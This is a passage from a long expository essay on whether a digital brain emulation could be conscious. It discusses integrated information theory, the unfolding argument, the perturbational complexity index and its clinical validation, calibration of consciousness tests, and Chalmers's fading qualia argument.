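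The argument assumes that each replacement does just what the original neuron did. If so, the person's behaviour never changes, including what they say about their own experience. Yet according to IIT, their consciousness has almost gone by the end. Shanahan takes the theory to imply that consciousness fades gradually, but it might instead disappear in jumps. Tononi and Koch predict that if the 200 million fibres between the two halves of a brain weakened little by little, one experience would suddenly split into two.

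Shanahan then imagines that the person is Tononi, who doesn't know about the procedure. The simulated Tononi still defends IIT and insists that he is conscious. When he sees a scan showing that his biological neurons are inactive, he can reject the scan, deny that he is conscious, or accept that a simulated brain can be conscious. Shanahan expects him to choose the last, because the original Tononi regards his own consciousness as the one thing he cannot doubt. The original Tononi would have to reply that the simulated one is mistaken.

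This reply is weak because the original has no better grounds for his own claim. He hasn't analysed his brain and found that its Φ is high, and the processes that lead him and his emulation to claim certainty correspond step by step.

IIT's supporters can answer that certainty comes from having an experience, not from the process that produces the words. Tononi and colleagues hold that a conscious system as a whole, rather than its individual neurons, causes a person's willed actions. On that view, the two men's claims have different causes. The position is consistent, but no observation of what the men do could confirm it, because every neuron and its replacement would do the same thing at the same time.

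In a less convincing variation, Shanahan offers the subject $10,000 to undergo torture while simulated, with the memory erased before the biological neurons take over again. A committed supporter of IIT should readily accept, but he expects everyone to refuse. Even someone who thought IIT 90 percent likely to be true would be sensible to refuse, since there would still be a 10 percent chance that the torture hurt.

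Shanahan suggests that the organisation that leads us to call people conscious may accompany a capacity to integrate information, and that a modified Φ could help to describe that organisation. The modified Φ would presumably apply to A's simulated network, and A would then get the same score as the woman did. Shanahan is not trying to reject IIT outright or to champion functionalism.

### The unfolding argument

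In 2019, Doerig and colleagues presented a more general objection, which they called the unfolding argument. It goes roughly as follows.

1. Scientists learn whether a subject is conscious from what the subject does, such as speaking or pressing a button.
2. For any network with feedback, there is a feed-forward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. By IIT, the feed-forward network has a Φ of zero.
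4. IIT therefore implies that two systems can differ completely in consciousness while giving scientists identical evidence.

The critics conclude that IIT is either false or impossible to test.

An example from Kanai and Ma shows how unfolding works. A small network has two variables, x and y, and receives an input u, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step,

xₜ₊₁ = yₜ and yₜ₊₁ = xₜ ⊕ uₜ

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. The output is x. If both variables start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, the outputs are 0, 0, 1, 0. A network with feedback needs only two memory cells, which it overwrites at each step. The unfolded version has a fresh pair of cells for every step and never overwrites any of them, so it needs eight cells for these three steps. Signals run only forwards through it, but it gives the same outputs.

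Unfolding a brain would take an impractical amount of hardware. Unfolding one hour of activity in one-millisecond steps would take about 3.6 million copies of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or 3 × 10¹⁷ neurons in all. But the argument only requires that such a network be possible.

IIT's supporters accept that two systems can behave identically when only one is conscious. In 2014, five years before the unfolding argument, Tononi and Koch described a feed-forward network that behaves just like a person and called it a perfect zombie. But they reject the idea that behaviour must be an equally good guide to consciousness in every kind of system. They would first test IIT where we are most confident about consciousness, for example by checking whether integrated information collapses under general anaesthesia and returns in dreams. If it passed such tests, they would extend it to infants, animals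 and finally machines.

Scientists often extend a theory in this way. But human brains have extensive feedback and also perform the functions that go with being awake. When an anaesthetic disrupts both, the result can't show which of them consciousness depends on, and the verdict on copy A depends on the answer.

### The same states under different names

An unfolded network is much larger than the original, so a supporter of IIT could argue that it isn't doing the same thing. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (Hanson and Walker, 2019) removes this difference. It constructs pairs of networks with the same number of units and with internal states that correspond one to one, but only one network in each pair has feedback between its units.

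The networks in their simplest pair have two units each. In both networks, the second unit turns on if at least one unit was on at the previous step. In the AND/OR network, the first unit turns on if both units were on, while in the COPY/OR network it copies its own previous value.

| Current state | Next state, AND/OR | Next state, COPY/OR |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 01 | 01 |
| 10 | 01 | 11 |
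| 11 | 11 | 11 |

If the labels of states 01 and 11 are swapped in the AND/OR network, it follows exactly the same rule as the COPY/OR network. Yet in version 3.0 of IIT, which Hanson and Walker used, the AND/OR network has a Φ above zero in every state, while the COPY/OR network has a Φ of zero. They argue that a change of labels can't make the difference between experience and none, and that any measure of consciousness should give both networks the same value.

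IIT's supporters can reply that these are more than labels, because which unit is on is a physical fact. Suppose both networks are in state 11 and an experimenter switches the second unit off. In the AND/OR network, the first unit turns off at the next step. In the COPY/OR network it stays on, because the second unit cannot affect it. Hanson and Walker recognise that one can define behaviour by its physical implementation, as IIT does, but see no way to test whether the difference matters to experience.

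Their construction also works only for some computations. The network's states must divide into two equal groups whose members always move together, those groups must divide in half in the same way, and so on down to single states. Hanson and Walker know of no general way to predict which computations allow this, and for some computations a network without feedback needs more units. There is no evidence that the woman's brain has a feed-forward equivalent of the same size. The example is a problem for the view that Φ depends only on what a system computes, but IIT's supporters have never claimed that, as their own tollbooth networks show.

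### Could a simulation have the right causal structure?

Kanai and Ma defend the possibility of simulated consciousness without relying on outputs alone. They assume that consciousness depends on a system's own causal organisation, including how its internal parts would respond if someone interfered with them. They argue that a computer can physically have this organisation, even if its users call what it does a simulation. Anything that depends only on the organisation must then be the same in the computer as in the original. They acknowledge that this conclusion follows almost at once from their definitions, so the argument depends on whether its assumptions are right.

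Their test excludes some systems that behave correctly. In the small network with variables x and y, an experimenter can keep y at 1 by holding one memory cell at that value. In the unfolded network, the experimenter would have to fix a separate cell for every step, because no single part corresponds to y at every step. A giant table that stores the right output for every possible sequence of inputs also fails, because it need not contain anything that corresponds to y. But a computer with one lasting register for x and another for y passes.

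This answers the unfolding argument without ruling out digital computers in general. Copy A looks like a reasonable candidate, because each of its neurons has a lasting place in memory, and if an experimenter changes the value stored there, the simulated neighbours respond as the woman's neurons would have. Kanai and Ma don't claim that existing computers pass, however. Whether a stored-program computer does depends on whether its states make a real causal difference or only seem to under a description that an observer imposes.

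Kanai and Ma disagree with IIT's supporters on two points. They see no reason to treat a computer's hardware elements as its basic units, because a combination of elements might capture its organisation better. They also leave open whether a system can be conscious at more than one scale at once, which IIT rules out. If it can, A's simulated neurons could support an experience at a large scale even though its transistors are more tightly integrated at a smaller one. Kanai and Ma don't claim to have shown that IIT is wrong about this.

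Their account, unlike IIT, makes the accuracy of the copying matter. If small changes in organisation cause only small changes in experience, then

difference in experience ≤ L × difference in organisation

for some constant L. Suppose both differences run from 0 to 1 and A's organisation differs from the woman's by 0.01. If L is 10, her experience and A's differ by at most 0.1. If L is 1,000, the formula allows any difference at all. Nobody knows the value of L, or has an agreed way to measure either difference.

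*From cacophony to hierarchy*, by Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), treats much of the debate about conscious machines as a disagreement over which level of description matters. Its five levels are behaviour, computation, internal causal structure, the organism, and the organism in its environment. A and C match in behaviour and computation, so the disputed difference between them is in their physical causal structure.

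### What Φ could reveal about a copy

If Albantakis and Tononi are right that the software makes no difference, IIT's conclusion about the computer that runs A would stay the same if it instead ran a damaged version missing half of the woman's memories, or a weather forecast. Moving the good copy to hardware like C's could reverse that conclusion, even with every simulated synapse unchanged. And if engineers built the same kind of hardware from a stranger's connectome, it would presumably score about as high as C. Physical Φ is therefore not a measure of fidelity, because IIT's conclusion about a digital emulation depends on the machine's design and not on how well the researchers copied the brain.

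Simulated Φ depends on the copy, but it would be a poor way to find mistakes in it. If the scan had missed most of the fibres between the two halves of the woman's brain, the simulated network might split into two systems, but researchers could discover the missing fibres much more easily by counting. A few wrong connections might destroy a memory and barely affect Φ.

IIT could still influence the choice of hardware. Functionalists would expect A and C to have the same experiences, but under IIT, C is the better candidate for consciousness. Someone who wanted a conscious copy and was unsure which view was right would have a reason to choose C. An operator with the same uncertainty would also have a reason not to treat A as incapable of suffering, because a low physical Φ rules out suffering only if IIT is true.

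## Can a clinical measure of consciousness be applied to an emulation?

Some patients with severe brain injuries open their eyes but never respond, so doctors can't find out whether they are conscious by asking. An emulation's operator would face a similar problem. Nobody can calculate Φ for these patients either, but IIT inspired a test that clinicians can carry out in a few hours. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) scores the complexity of the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse. It has worked well in people, and researchers have already computed versions of it for simulated human brains.

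### From a magnetic pulse to a number

*Segregated brain state during hypnosis* (Tuominen, Kallio and colleagues, 2021) describes how PCI was used on a single volunteer.

1. **Pulse.** A coil held against the head sends a brief magnetic pulse through the skull, which makes some of the neurons underneath fire. The volunteer received about 170 pulses in each condition, with noise playing through earplugs to mask the sound of the coil.
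2. **EEG.** The researchers record the response with 64 electrodes.
3. **Sources.** Software estimates which patches of cortex produced the blended signals.
4. **Zeros and ones.** The researchers make a table with a row for each patch and a column for each moment. They enter a 1 where the activity after the pulse is larger than chance would explain, and a 0 everywhere else. To find out what chance can produce, they shuffle the recording from before the pulse 1,000 times.
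5. **Compression.** They read the table as one long string and count how many different "words" a compression program needs to describe it.
6. **Normalisation.** They divide that count by the count for a random string of the same length with the same share of ones.

The count in step 5 is the Lempel–Ziv complexity. In a common version, the program reads from left to right and ends a word as soon as it reaches a stretch of digits that has not occurred before. Here are two strings of 16 digits, each with eight ones.

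| String | Words | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 0101010101010101 | 0 · 1 · 01010101010101 | 3 |
| 0110001011100101 | 0 · 1 · 10 · 001 · 0111 · 00101 | 6 |

In the first string, everything after the opening 0 and 1 repeats what came before, so the third word runs to the end. New sequences keep appearing in the second string. For example, its third word is 10 because 1 has already occurred but 10 has not.

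Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, give the normalised score as

PCI = LZ / (L × H / log₂ L), with H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where LZ is the number of words, L the length of the string and p the share of ones. Both strings above have L = 16 and H = 1, so the divisor is 4 and the scores are 0.75 and 1.5. A score above 1 is possible only because the divisor is an approximation for very long strings. For a table with 300,000 entries, half of them ones, it is about 16,500 words. An alternating string of that length would still need only three words and would score practically 0, while a random one would score about 1. H allows for the fact that a table with few ones is easier to compress. If only a tenth of the entries were ones, the divisor would fall to about 7,700.

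*General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* (Arena, Comolatti and colleagues, 2021) explains that a brain scores low if its response is brief and stays near the coil, or if the response spreads everywhere but looks the same everywhere. Either response produces a table that compresses well. A high score requires a response that reaches many areas and differs between them. Awake people score in the middle of the range, well below the 1 that a random table gets.

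### How clinicians validated it

Casali and colleagues introduced PCI in *A theoretically based index of consciousness independent of sensory processing and behavior* (2013) and tested it on 32 healthy volunteers and 20 patients with brain injuries. The volunteers scored consistently high when awake, and much lower in dreamless sleep and under the anaesthetics midazolam, xenon and propofol. The difference held even when the researchers varied the strength and location of the pulse.

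Casarotto and colleagues followed with a larger study, *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016). They first looked for the score that best separated conscious from unconscious conditions in 150 people who could report their experiences, either at the time or after waking, and found that a cut-off of 0.31 did so perfectly. They then applied it to 38 minimally conscious patients, who cannot communicate but show some signs of awareness, such as following a moving object with their eyes. The cut-off classified 36 as conscious, a sensitivity of 94.7 percent.

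The perfect result slightly overstates the measure's accuracy, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same 150 people. The result for the patients is a fairer test, but with only 38 patients, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 82 to 99 percent.

The standard in the first group was human report. The most impressive evidence for PCI is that it matches people's reports even when their behaviour doesn't show whether they are conscious. Breyton and colleagues reanalysed recordings from 15 volunteers who had received xenon, propofol or ketamine, with five in each group. All 15 became unresponsive. On waking, the xenon and propofol groups remembered nothing, while the ketamine group described vivid dreams. PCI had stayed above 0.31 under ketamine and fallen below it under the other two drugs.

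If someone has an experience under propofol and forgets it, however, the study counts her as unconscious, and a low PCI score is counted as correct. For minimally conscious patients the standard is behaviour, and for fully unresponsive patients there is no standard. Casarotto's team tested 43 fully unresponsive patients, and nine scored above the cut-off. Either the nine were conscious and unable to show it, or PCI was wrong about them. The first possibility is worth taking seriously because the test was calibrated on human brains like theirs.

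### Why the cut-off belongs to one procedure

The figure of 0.31 applies only to one method of stimulating, recording and calculating. *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice* (Claar, Rembado and colleagues, 2023) used a related score, state-transition PCI. Instead of reconstructing sources, this method breaks the EEG response into a few main components and counts how often each changes state. Across 31 sessions with 24 mice, the average score was 45.5 when the animals were awake and 16.5 under the anaesthetic isoflurane. The contrast resembles the human one, but this score has no upper limit of 1, so neither number can be meaningfully compared with 0.31.

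The mouse scores also varied for reasons that seem to have little to do with whether the animal was conscious. In awake mice, stimulating the deep layers of the cortex gave an average score of 52.7, and stimulating the upper layers gave 35.6. In eight mice with enough data to compare, the average was 55.2 at rest and 39.9 while running, although a running mouse is presumably no less conscious than a resting one. Setting a cut-off for mice would require holding the electrode depth and the animal's activity constant.

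Claar and colleagues also traced part of the response to a circuit linking the cortex and thalamus. A pulse to the deep layers of the cortex made nearby neurons fire briefly, then fall silent for about 125 milliseconds before firing again. Neurons in the thalamus followed the same pattern but fired again about 36 milliseconds before those in the cortex. The team infers that bursts from the thalamus drive the late part of the EEG response. This late part was weaker in running mice and disappeared under anaesthesia.

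### Simulated brains that wake and sleep

Coarse whole-brain computer models, in which a few equations represent millions of neurons, reproduce the rise and fall of PCI. This suggests that PCI does not depend on anything only a living brain has.

*A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics* (Goldman, Kusch and colleagues, 2023) describes TVB-AdEx, a model of the human cortex with 68 regions connected according to a scan of one person's nerve tracts. The model represents each region by the average firing rates of its excitatory and inhibitory neurons. The researchers varied "adaptation", the extent to which firing makes an excitatory neuron harder to excite for a while. In a living brain, chemicals such as acetylcholine keep adaptation low during wakefulness. With no adaptation, the model's regions fluctuated independently, much as in a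 waking brain, but when adaptation was strong they fell into the slow, synchronised waves of deep sleep.

The team then stimulated one region with a 50-millisecond pulse 40 times for each setting. In the wake-like state the response spread widely and lasted, while in the sleep-like state it stayed mostly local. PCI dropped sharply when adaptation rose from 40 to 60 picoamperes. No region of the model represents the thalamus, so the contrast cannot come from the circuit that Claar's team found in mice. A model can therefore produce the expected change in PCI through a different mechanism from an animal's.

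In *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*, Sacha, Tesler and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to anaesthetics. Propofol prolongs the effect of inhibitory synapses, so they lengthened the decay time of these synapses from 5 to 7 milliseconds. Ketamine and xenon block a receptor that prolongs excitation, so they shortened the decay time of excitatory synapses from 5 to 3.75 milliseconds. They also raised adaptation moderately for both kinds of anaesthetic. In 60 simulations per condition, PCI was clearly higher in simulated wakefulness than in simulated sleep or under either kind of anaesthetic.

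The result for the second kind is right for xenon but wrong for ketamine. In people, xenon lowers PCI but ketamine does not, and the model cannot separate the two drugs because it represents both by the same change. Elsewhere in the paper, Sacha and colleagues use these settings to model ketamine and correctly reproduce a different effect of the drug. A model can therefore reproduce ketamine's effect on one measure but not on PCI, for which ketamine provided some of the best human evidence.

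Unlike those two studies, *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity* (Stikvoort, Pérez-Ordoyo and colleagues, 2025) fitted its models to individual people's brain activity, using fMRI recordings from patients, healthy controls and sleepers. Each model has 90 regions, and the fitting adjusts the strength of the connections between them, separately in each direction. The team then disturbed every region of each model in turn and calculated a simulated version of state-transition PCI.

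| Models fitted to | People | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy sleepers, while awake | 18 | 173 | 41 |
| The same people in deep sleep | 18 | 131 | 33 |
| Healthy controls for the patients | 13 | 130 | 28 |
| Minimally conscious patients | 11 | 122 | 27 |
| Unresponsive patients | 10 | 116 | 22 |

The averages fall in the expected order within each data set. Models of people in normal wakefulness also tended to have more lopsided connections, where region A influences B more than B influences A. This asymmetry gives activity a direction in time, so a recording played backwards would look different. Stikvoort and colleagues argue that the asymmetry produces the complex responses.

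But the differences between the patient groups are small. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random score from the minimally conscious group would exceed one from the unresponsive group only about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Scores are even less comparable across data sets. Healthy people in deep sleep scored 131 and healthy people lying awake in another scanner scored 130, so no single cut-off could work for both data sets, even with the same software. All the models started from the wiring of healthy people, although the patients had brain damage. The team also did not compare its simulated scores with PCI measured in anyone.

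### Measures that need no pulse

Breyton and colleagues used a model with 84 regions to test whether the brain's spontaneous activity could replace the pulse. They varied the coupling, or how strongly the regions influenced one another. At weak coupling the regions acted independently, and at strong coupling the network locked into a fixed pattern. In between, groups of regions kept joining and separating. A pulse had a large effect only near this middle setting, where it raised the complexity of the activity up to fivefold.

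The same setting produced the highest "fluidity", which measures how much the pattern of correlations between regions changes over time. To calculate it, researchers correlate the activity of every pair of regions in a short time window, repeat this for later windows, and compare the patterns. Fluidity is high if some patterns recur and others are quite different, and low if the windows all resemble one another to the same degree.

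The team then tested the idea on the EEG of the 15 volunteers, recorded without any pulses. Fluidity perfectly separated the recordings with reported experience from those without it, as PCI had done. Another measure, the number of distinct activity patterns in a recording, was higher in wakefulness than under anaesthesia for every volunteer, including the five who dreamed under ketamine, so it tracked the drug better than the experience. Both results come from only 30 recordings and need repeating. They show that two reasonable measures of complexity can give conflicting results for a dreaming person, and that her report is needed to decide between them.

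### A wake-like score in a copy

If researchers had measured the woman's PCI before the scan, both awake and asleep, they could give copy A a simulated pulse and compare its PCI with hers. Testing the copy would be easier than testing a person in one respect, because they could run it from the same saved state with and without the pulse. Breyton's team did this with its model, using the same random numbers in both runs so that any difference came from the pulse.

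But to use the clinical cut-off, they would have to imitate the whole clinical procedure. They would need one model of how a magnetic field excites neurons under the skull and another of how the neurons' currents reach the electrodes. A mistake in either could change the score. The need to imitate the procedure also makes copy B hard to test, because none of its parts corresponds to the piece of cortex under the coil.

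A patient who scores 0.5 is very probably conscious, but the simulated brains are a good reason not to conclude the same of copy A if the work succeeded and it got that score. Goldman's model describes the whole cortex with a few hundred changing numbers. It has no memories, senses or language, and almost nobody thinks it is conscious. If it isn't, then a response that is complex in wakefulness and simple in sleep can occur without any experience, and the same response in copy A is weak evidence of experience. A faithful copy would score like the woman whether or not it was conscious, because its neurons react to a pulse as hers did.

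These models have not passed the real test, because none of their results can be compared with 0.31. Goldman's and Sacha's teams leave the length of the string out of their formula, Stikvoort's uses a different index, and Breyton's divides the score with a pulse by the score without one. But the real test would not be hard for a machine to pass. A program could store one random table of zeros and ones and play it back, as activity in the corresponding sources, after every pulse. Because the response would be the same each time, averaging over pulses would not remove it, and it would score close to 1, higher than any awake person.

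Functionalists and supporters of IIT, who usually disagree, can agree about such cases. To a functionalist, neither the playback program nor a network of 68 regions has the organisation of a mind. Supporters of IIT think consciousness depends on the physical machine, and PCI cannot detect the difference between copies A and C that IIT treats as decisive, because both would get the same score.

Defenders of PCI reply that it was meant only for brains. In a human brain, a complex response normally comes from the same interactions between cortex and thalamus that are at work when people report experiences, not from a stored random table. The coarse models are therefore no evidence against using PCI in hospitals.

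The reply is sound, but an emulation isn't a brain either, so by the same reasoning a high PCI wouldn't show that an emulation is conscious, which is what its builders want to know. They could answer that copy A is much more like a brain than a network of 68 regions is, since it reproduces every neuron and not just regional averages. That is true, but the case for A's consciousness would then rest on that likeness and on functionalism, and the PCI score, like the copy's own "yes", would add very little.

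### A sleep-like score in a copy

A low score would be more informative. If copy A was meant to be awake but scored like a sleeping person, something would be wrong with it. The fault might lie in adaptation, since a moderate change in adaptation was enough to turn waking activity into slow waves in Goldman's model. Adaptation depends on ion channels and chemical signals, which a scan of the wiring largely misses, so a copy could have every synapse in the right place and still be unable to wake up.

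The researchers would first have to rule out a fault in the test. A pulse in the wrong place can evoke a poor response from a healthy brain, so clinicians stimulate several places and keep the highest score, and the researchers would need to do the same with the copy. They might also notice the problem without PCI, by looking for slow waves in the simulated EEG or by talking to the copy. PCI would be most useful early on, before the copy had a simulated body or could speak. It would not help establish whose brain had been copied, since a stranger's waking brain would also give a wake-like score.

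A low score would also not show that the copy felt nothing. Two of Casarotto's 38 minimally conscious patients scored below the cut-off despite showing signs of awareness, even though the test was being used as intended, on human brains. An operator who deleted a copy because of its low score would be relying on a cut-off that nobody has tested on emulations.

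## How could a proxy for consciousness be shown to be valid?

Clinicians could check PCI's cut-off against people's own reports. To check it on emulations in the same way, researchers would need some emulations already known to be conscious and some known not to be, but nobody would know whether any emulation was conscious.

A test of consciousness that works well in people won't necessarily work well for computer programs. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024) discusses a test in which doctors ask an unresponsive patient to imagine playing tennis and then look for the matching brain activity. Few unconscious patients would pass, so the test has high specificity. Its sensitivity is lower, because a conscious patient may fail by not hearing the request. For computer programs, the test may be more sensitive than specific, because a conscious program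 could probably follow commands, but so could many programs that feel nothing.

Some patients later recover, and Bayne and colleagues think it reasonable to judge a test by whether it predicts recovery. An emulation will never recover into a state in which everyone agrees that it is conscious, so a test on emulations can't be judged this way.

### Calibration without a standard

The makers of early thermometers had a similar problem. To check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, they needed a thermometer they could already trust. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how scientists solved this problem. They began with instruments that roughly agreed with sensations of hot and cold, and then compared the instruments with one another. In the 1840s the physicist Henri Victor Regnault looked for a type of thermometer whose readings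 would stay consistent when he changed details that shouldn't matter. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely even when he varied the density of the air. Later, scientists used thermodynamics to define temperature independently of any particular substance, and used that definition to correct the instruments further.

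The philosopher Matthias Michel's *Calibration in Consciousness Science* argues that researchers can calibrate tests for consciousness. McKilliam's *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* explains that the argument involves two fallible sources of evidence: people's reports of whether they saw something, and experimenters' measurements of how well people detect it. Michel sees no contradiction in using one to correct the other. He gives the example of someone who puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in a lukewarm bucket. The water in the bucket feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, so it is sensible to believe a thermometer instead.

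McKilliam accepts Michel's conclusion but thinks that the bucket example doesn't support it. The water can't be both warm and cool, so the sensations in the two hands conflict, and we know that at least one is wrong before we look at the thermometer. Reports of experience often don't conflict in this way. If one person says that she has vivid mental images and another says that he has none, both may be right. Another worry concerns the second source of evidence, measures of detection. We trust these measures partly because, in our own case, detecting things goes together with experiencing them, so it is hard to see how they could overrule the reports they were based on.

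McKilliam's remedy is to keep looking for the underlying regularity that best explains most of the evidence, and then use it to correct individual reports. This may work well for disputes about mental images. He is less optimistic about the field as a whole, and in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* he thinks that testing theories and refining measures both face serious challenges.

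Copy A would give researchers less evidence than people do. Its reports would not contradict its behaviour, its simulated activity or its PCI, because all of these follow from the same functional organisation. Measures of its material or physical wiring, such as physical Φ, would disagree with them, and nobody has a third kind of measure to decide which is right.

### From people to other populations

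On a Templeton World Charity Foundation page, Bayne has described the ideal test of consciousness as "something like a thermometer that you could point at any substance". He and his colleagues don't expect such a test soon, and they discuss three ways to defend a test in the meantime.

One way to validate a proxy for consciousness is to argue that it is a variant of a test we already accept. Doctors regard a patient who squeezes a hand on request as conscious, so they have reason to say the same of a patient who imagines tennis on request. This argument applies only to the population in which the accepted test works.

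Another way is to derive the test from a theory, as PCI's inventors did from IIT. But researchers take at least 22 theories of consciousness seriously. Most were written with healthy adults in mind, and it is often unclear what they imply for anything else. The procedure may also be circular, since finding out which theory is true requires tests for consciousness.

Bayne and colleagues prefer to treat consciousness as a natural kind, a category whose members share an underlying nature, as samples of gold do. Researchers would start with several tests that agree in adults who can report their experiences. They would then apply these tests to neighbouring groups, such as sleepers, patients and infants, and see which still agreed. They would use the results to revise their confidence in each test, including its use in healthy adults, before moving on to animals and finally to artificial systems.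 If a patient imagined tennis on request but showed no sign of following a story, researchers would ask which test had the better record in similar people.

Scientists extended the range of thermometers in the same stepwise way. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so a mercury thermometer is useless at −60 °C. An alcohol thermometer still works there, and a scientist can trust it because its readings match those of a mercury thermometer at temperatures where both work.

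It is hard to say which populations are an emulation's neighbours. Copy A is closer to a healthy adult than a newborn baby is if closeness means similar behaviour and functional organisation, but further away than an octopus if it means similar material. Bayne and colleagues leave the choice between such definitions open and hope that research on consciousness will guide it. That is reasonable for infants and octopuses, but for A, choosing a definition nearly answers whether it is conscious, which is what the test was supposed to find out.

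The intermediate steps probably couldn't supply the missing evidence either. Sleepers, patients, infants and octopuses differ in many ways, so studying them might show that consciousness doesn't require language, say, or a cortex. But they are all made of living cells, so studying them can't show whether consciousness requires living cells.

An experimenter might try to vary the material separately by replacing part of a volunteer's brain with electronics that do the same job. This would provide an overlap between people and machines, like the one between mercury and alcohol thermometers. But if the electronics do the same job, the volunteer will give the same report whether or not her experience changes.

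Some philosophers would not ask for this kind of validation. Shanahan thinks that a theory of consciousness has to be judged by how well it works in science and everyday life, and that we will find out how to regard a human-level artificial intelligence only by living with one. He may be right about how people will decide. But people readily see minds in anything that seems to act with a purpose, so they might well accept copy B too. The woman also has to decide about the scan before anyone has lived with her copy.

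### What the theories imply about a perfect copy

Even if functional tests proved that copies A and C both match the woman, whether either is conscious would still depend on which theory of consciousness is correct.

| View of what consciousness requires | Copy A, software on an ordinary computer | Copy C, hardware wired like her brain |
|---|---|---|
| The right functional organisation | Conscious | Conscious |
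| The right organisation, with continuous (analogue) processing | Not conscious | Conscious if its circuits are analogue |
| Integrated causal power (IIT) | Probably hardly conscious | Conscious if its physical parts meet IIT's conditions |
| Living tissue | Not conscious | Not conscious |
| The right electromagnetic field | Probably not conscious | Depends on the field its circuits produce |

The second row comes from *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* by Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), which sorts 14 objections to digital consciousness by how much each would rule out. They point out that someone can believe the mind is a kind of computation and still deny that a digital machine could have one.

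The philosopher John Searle is the best-known defender of the view that consciousness is a biological process, which a program can imitate but not produce. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has also challenged the idea that computation is enough, and explores whether consciousness depends on being alive. Field theories start from the fact that active neurons generate electromagnetic fields. A's processor generates them too, but their shape follows the layout of the chip, not the layout of the woman's brain.

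Kanai and Ma argue that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation must identify the relevant structure that it lacks. Supporters of these views can name one, such as metabolism or the shape of a field, but they have more trouble showing that it matters to experience apart from its effects on what neurons do. Functionalists have trouble showing that the brain's organisation is enough on its own, because every brain they can point to also has a metabolism and a field.

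Chandaria and colleagues built a probabilistic model that combines a person's confidence in various theories of consciousness with evidence about a system. When they applied it to current language models and varied only the assumptions, the probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. They warn against treating these figures as an established range, since they chose the inputs to illustrate different positions. Confidence in each theory affected the result as much as the reading of the evidence did. A perfect copy of a brain would make the evidence about function much clearer but would not reduce the disagreement about theories.

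### An experiment on two of the theories

The table would be shorter if experiments could eliminate some of the theories. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published the largest direct test so far, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely enough for memory, speech and planning to use it. The theory holds that in humans this broadcast depends heavily on the front of the brain. IIT's supporters expect consciousness to arise mainly at the back.

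Supporters of both theories agreed on the experiment and registered their predictions before the data came in. The consortium then showed 256 people clearly visible pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. It recorded their brain activity with fMRI, magnetoencephalography, or electrodes that surgeons had already placed inside the skulls of epilepsy patients.

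| | IIT's prediction | Global workspace prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where activity reflects what the person sees | At the back of the cortex | Also in the prefrontal cortex | Both, but the prefrontal cortex reflected only some of what people saw |
| Activity while the picture stays on | Lasts as long as the picture, at the back | A burst when the picture appears and another when it goes | Lasting activity at the back; generally no burst when the picture went |
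| Which areas synchronise | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | Front and back, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back; some between frontal and early visual areas |

Each theory got something right and failed on a prediction that its supporters had considered important. The lack of lasting synchrony is a problem for IIT, which holds that connections between neurons determine what an experience is like. The missing burst is a problem for global workspace theory, because people presumably notice when a picture disappears. Supporters of both theories can revise the details, so the experiment eliminated neither. It also did not compare seen pictures with unseen ones, because everyone saw all of them.

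A clear win for one theory would not have settled much about emulations either. Copy A would simulate all this activity, with the same timing and locations, whichever theory had predicted it correctly. Stanislas Dehaene, a leading defender of the global workspace, sees no reason why a simulation of the relevant brain architecture should not be conscious. Yet Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, uses Dehaene's account of conscious brain activity to sketch a theory in which consciousness requires neurons. Dehaene and Mogensen could accept every result of every such experiment and still disagree about whether A is conscious.

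### Replacing neurons one at a time

If experiments can't separate organisation from material, a philosophical argument might. The best-known version of the gradual-replacement story that Shanahan turned against IIT is in Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. Chalmers argues that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. If he is right, researchers only need to establish that copy A's organisation matches the woman's, and don't need a consciousness meter.

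He defines a functional organisation by the number of parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's state depends on earlier states and on inputs. Copy A's builders tried to match this organisation neuron by neuron.

1. Suppose that a silicon system, Robot, has the same functional organisation as a conscious person but no experience.
2. Engineers could turn the person into a system like Robot by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same job. The organisation would stay the same throughout.
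3. Somewhere along the way, experience must either vanish all at once or fade.
4. If it vanishes all at once, a single neuron makes the difference between vivid experience and none. No known law of nature has a gap like that.
5. If it fades, someone partway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe, sees a faint pink where the original person saw bright red. Joe still says, and apparently believes, that he sees bright red, because his organisation hasn't changed. He is rational and attentive, and he is wrong about almost everything he experiences.
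6. Both outcomes are very implausible, so Robot probably is conscious.

This argument does not settle whether Robot's experiences are like the person's, since red might gradually turn into an equally vivid blue without making anyone's reports of vividness false. Chalmers addresses this possibility with his "dancing qualia" argument.

1. Suppose that Robot sees blue where the person sees red.
2. Compare brains in which 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 percent of the neurons are chips. Red and blue are too different for all ten steps to be unnoticeable, so two neighbouring brains must differ noticeably in what they experience.
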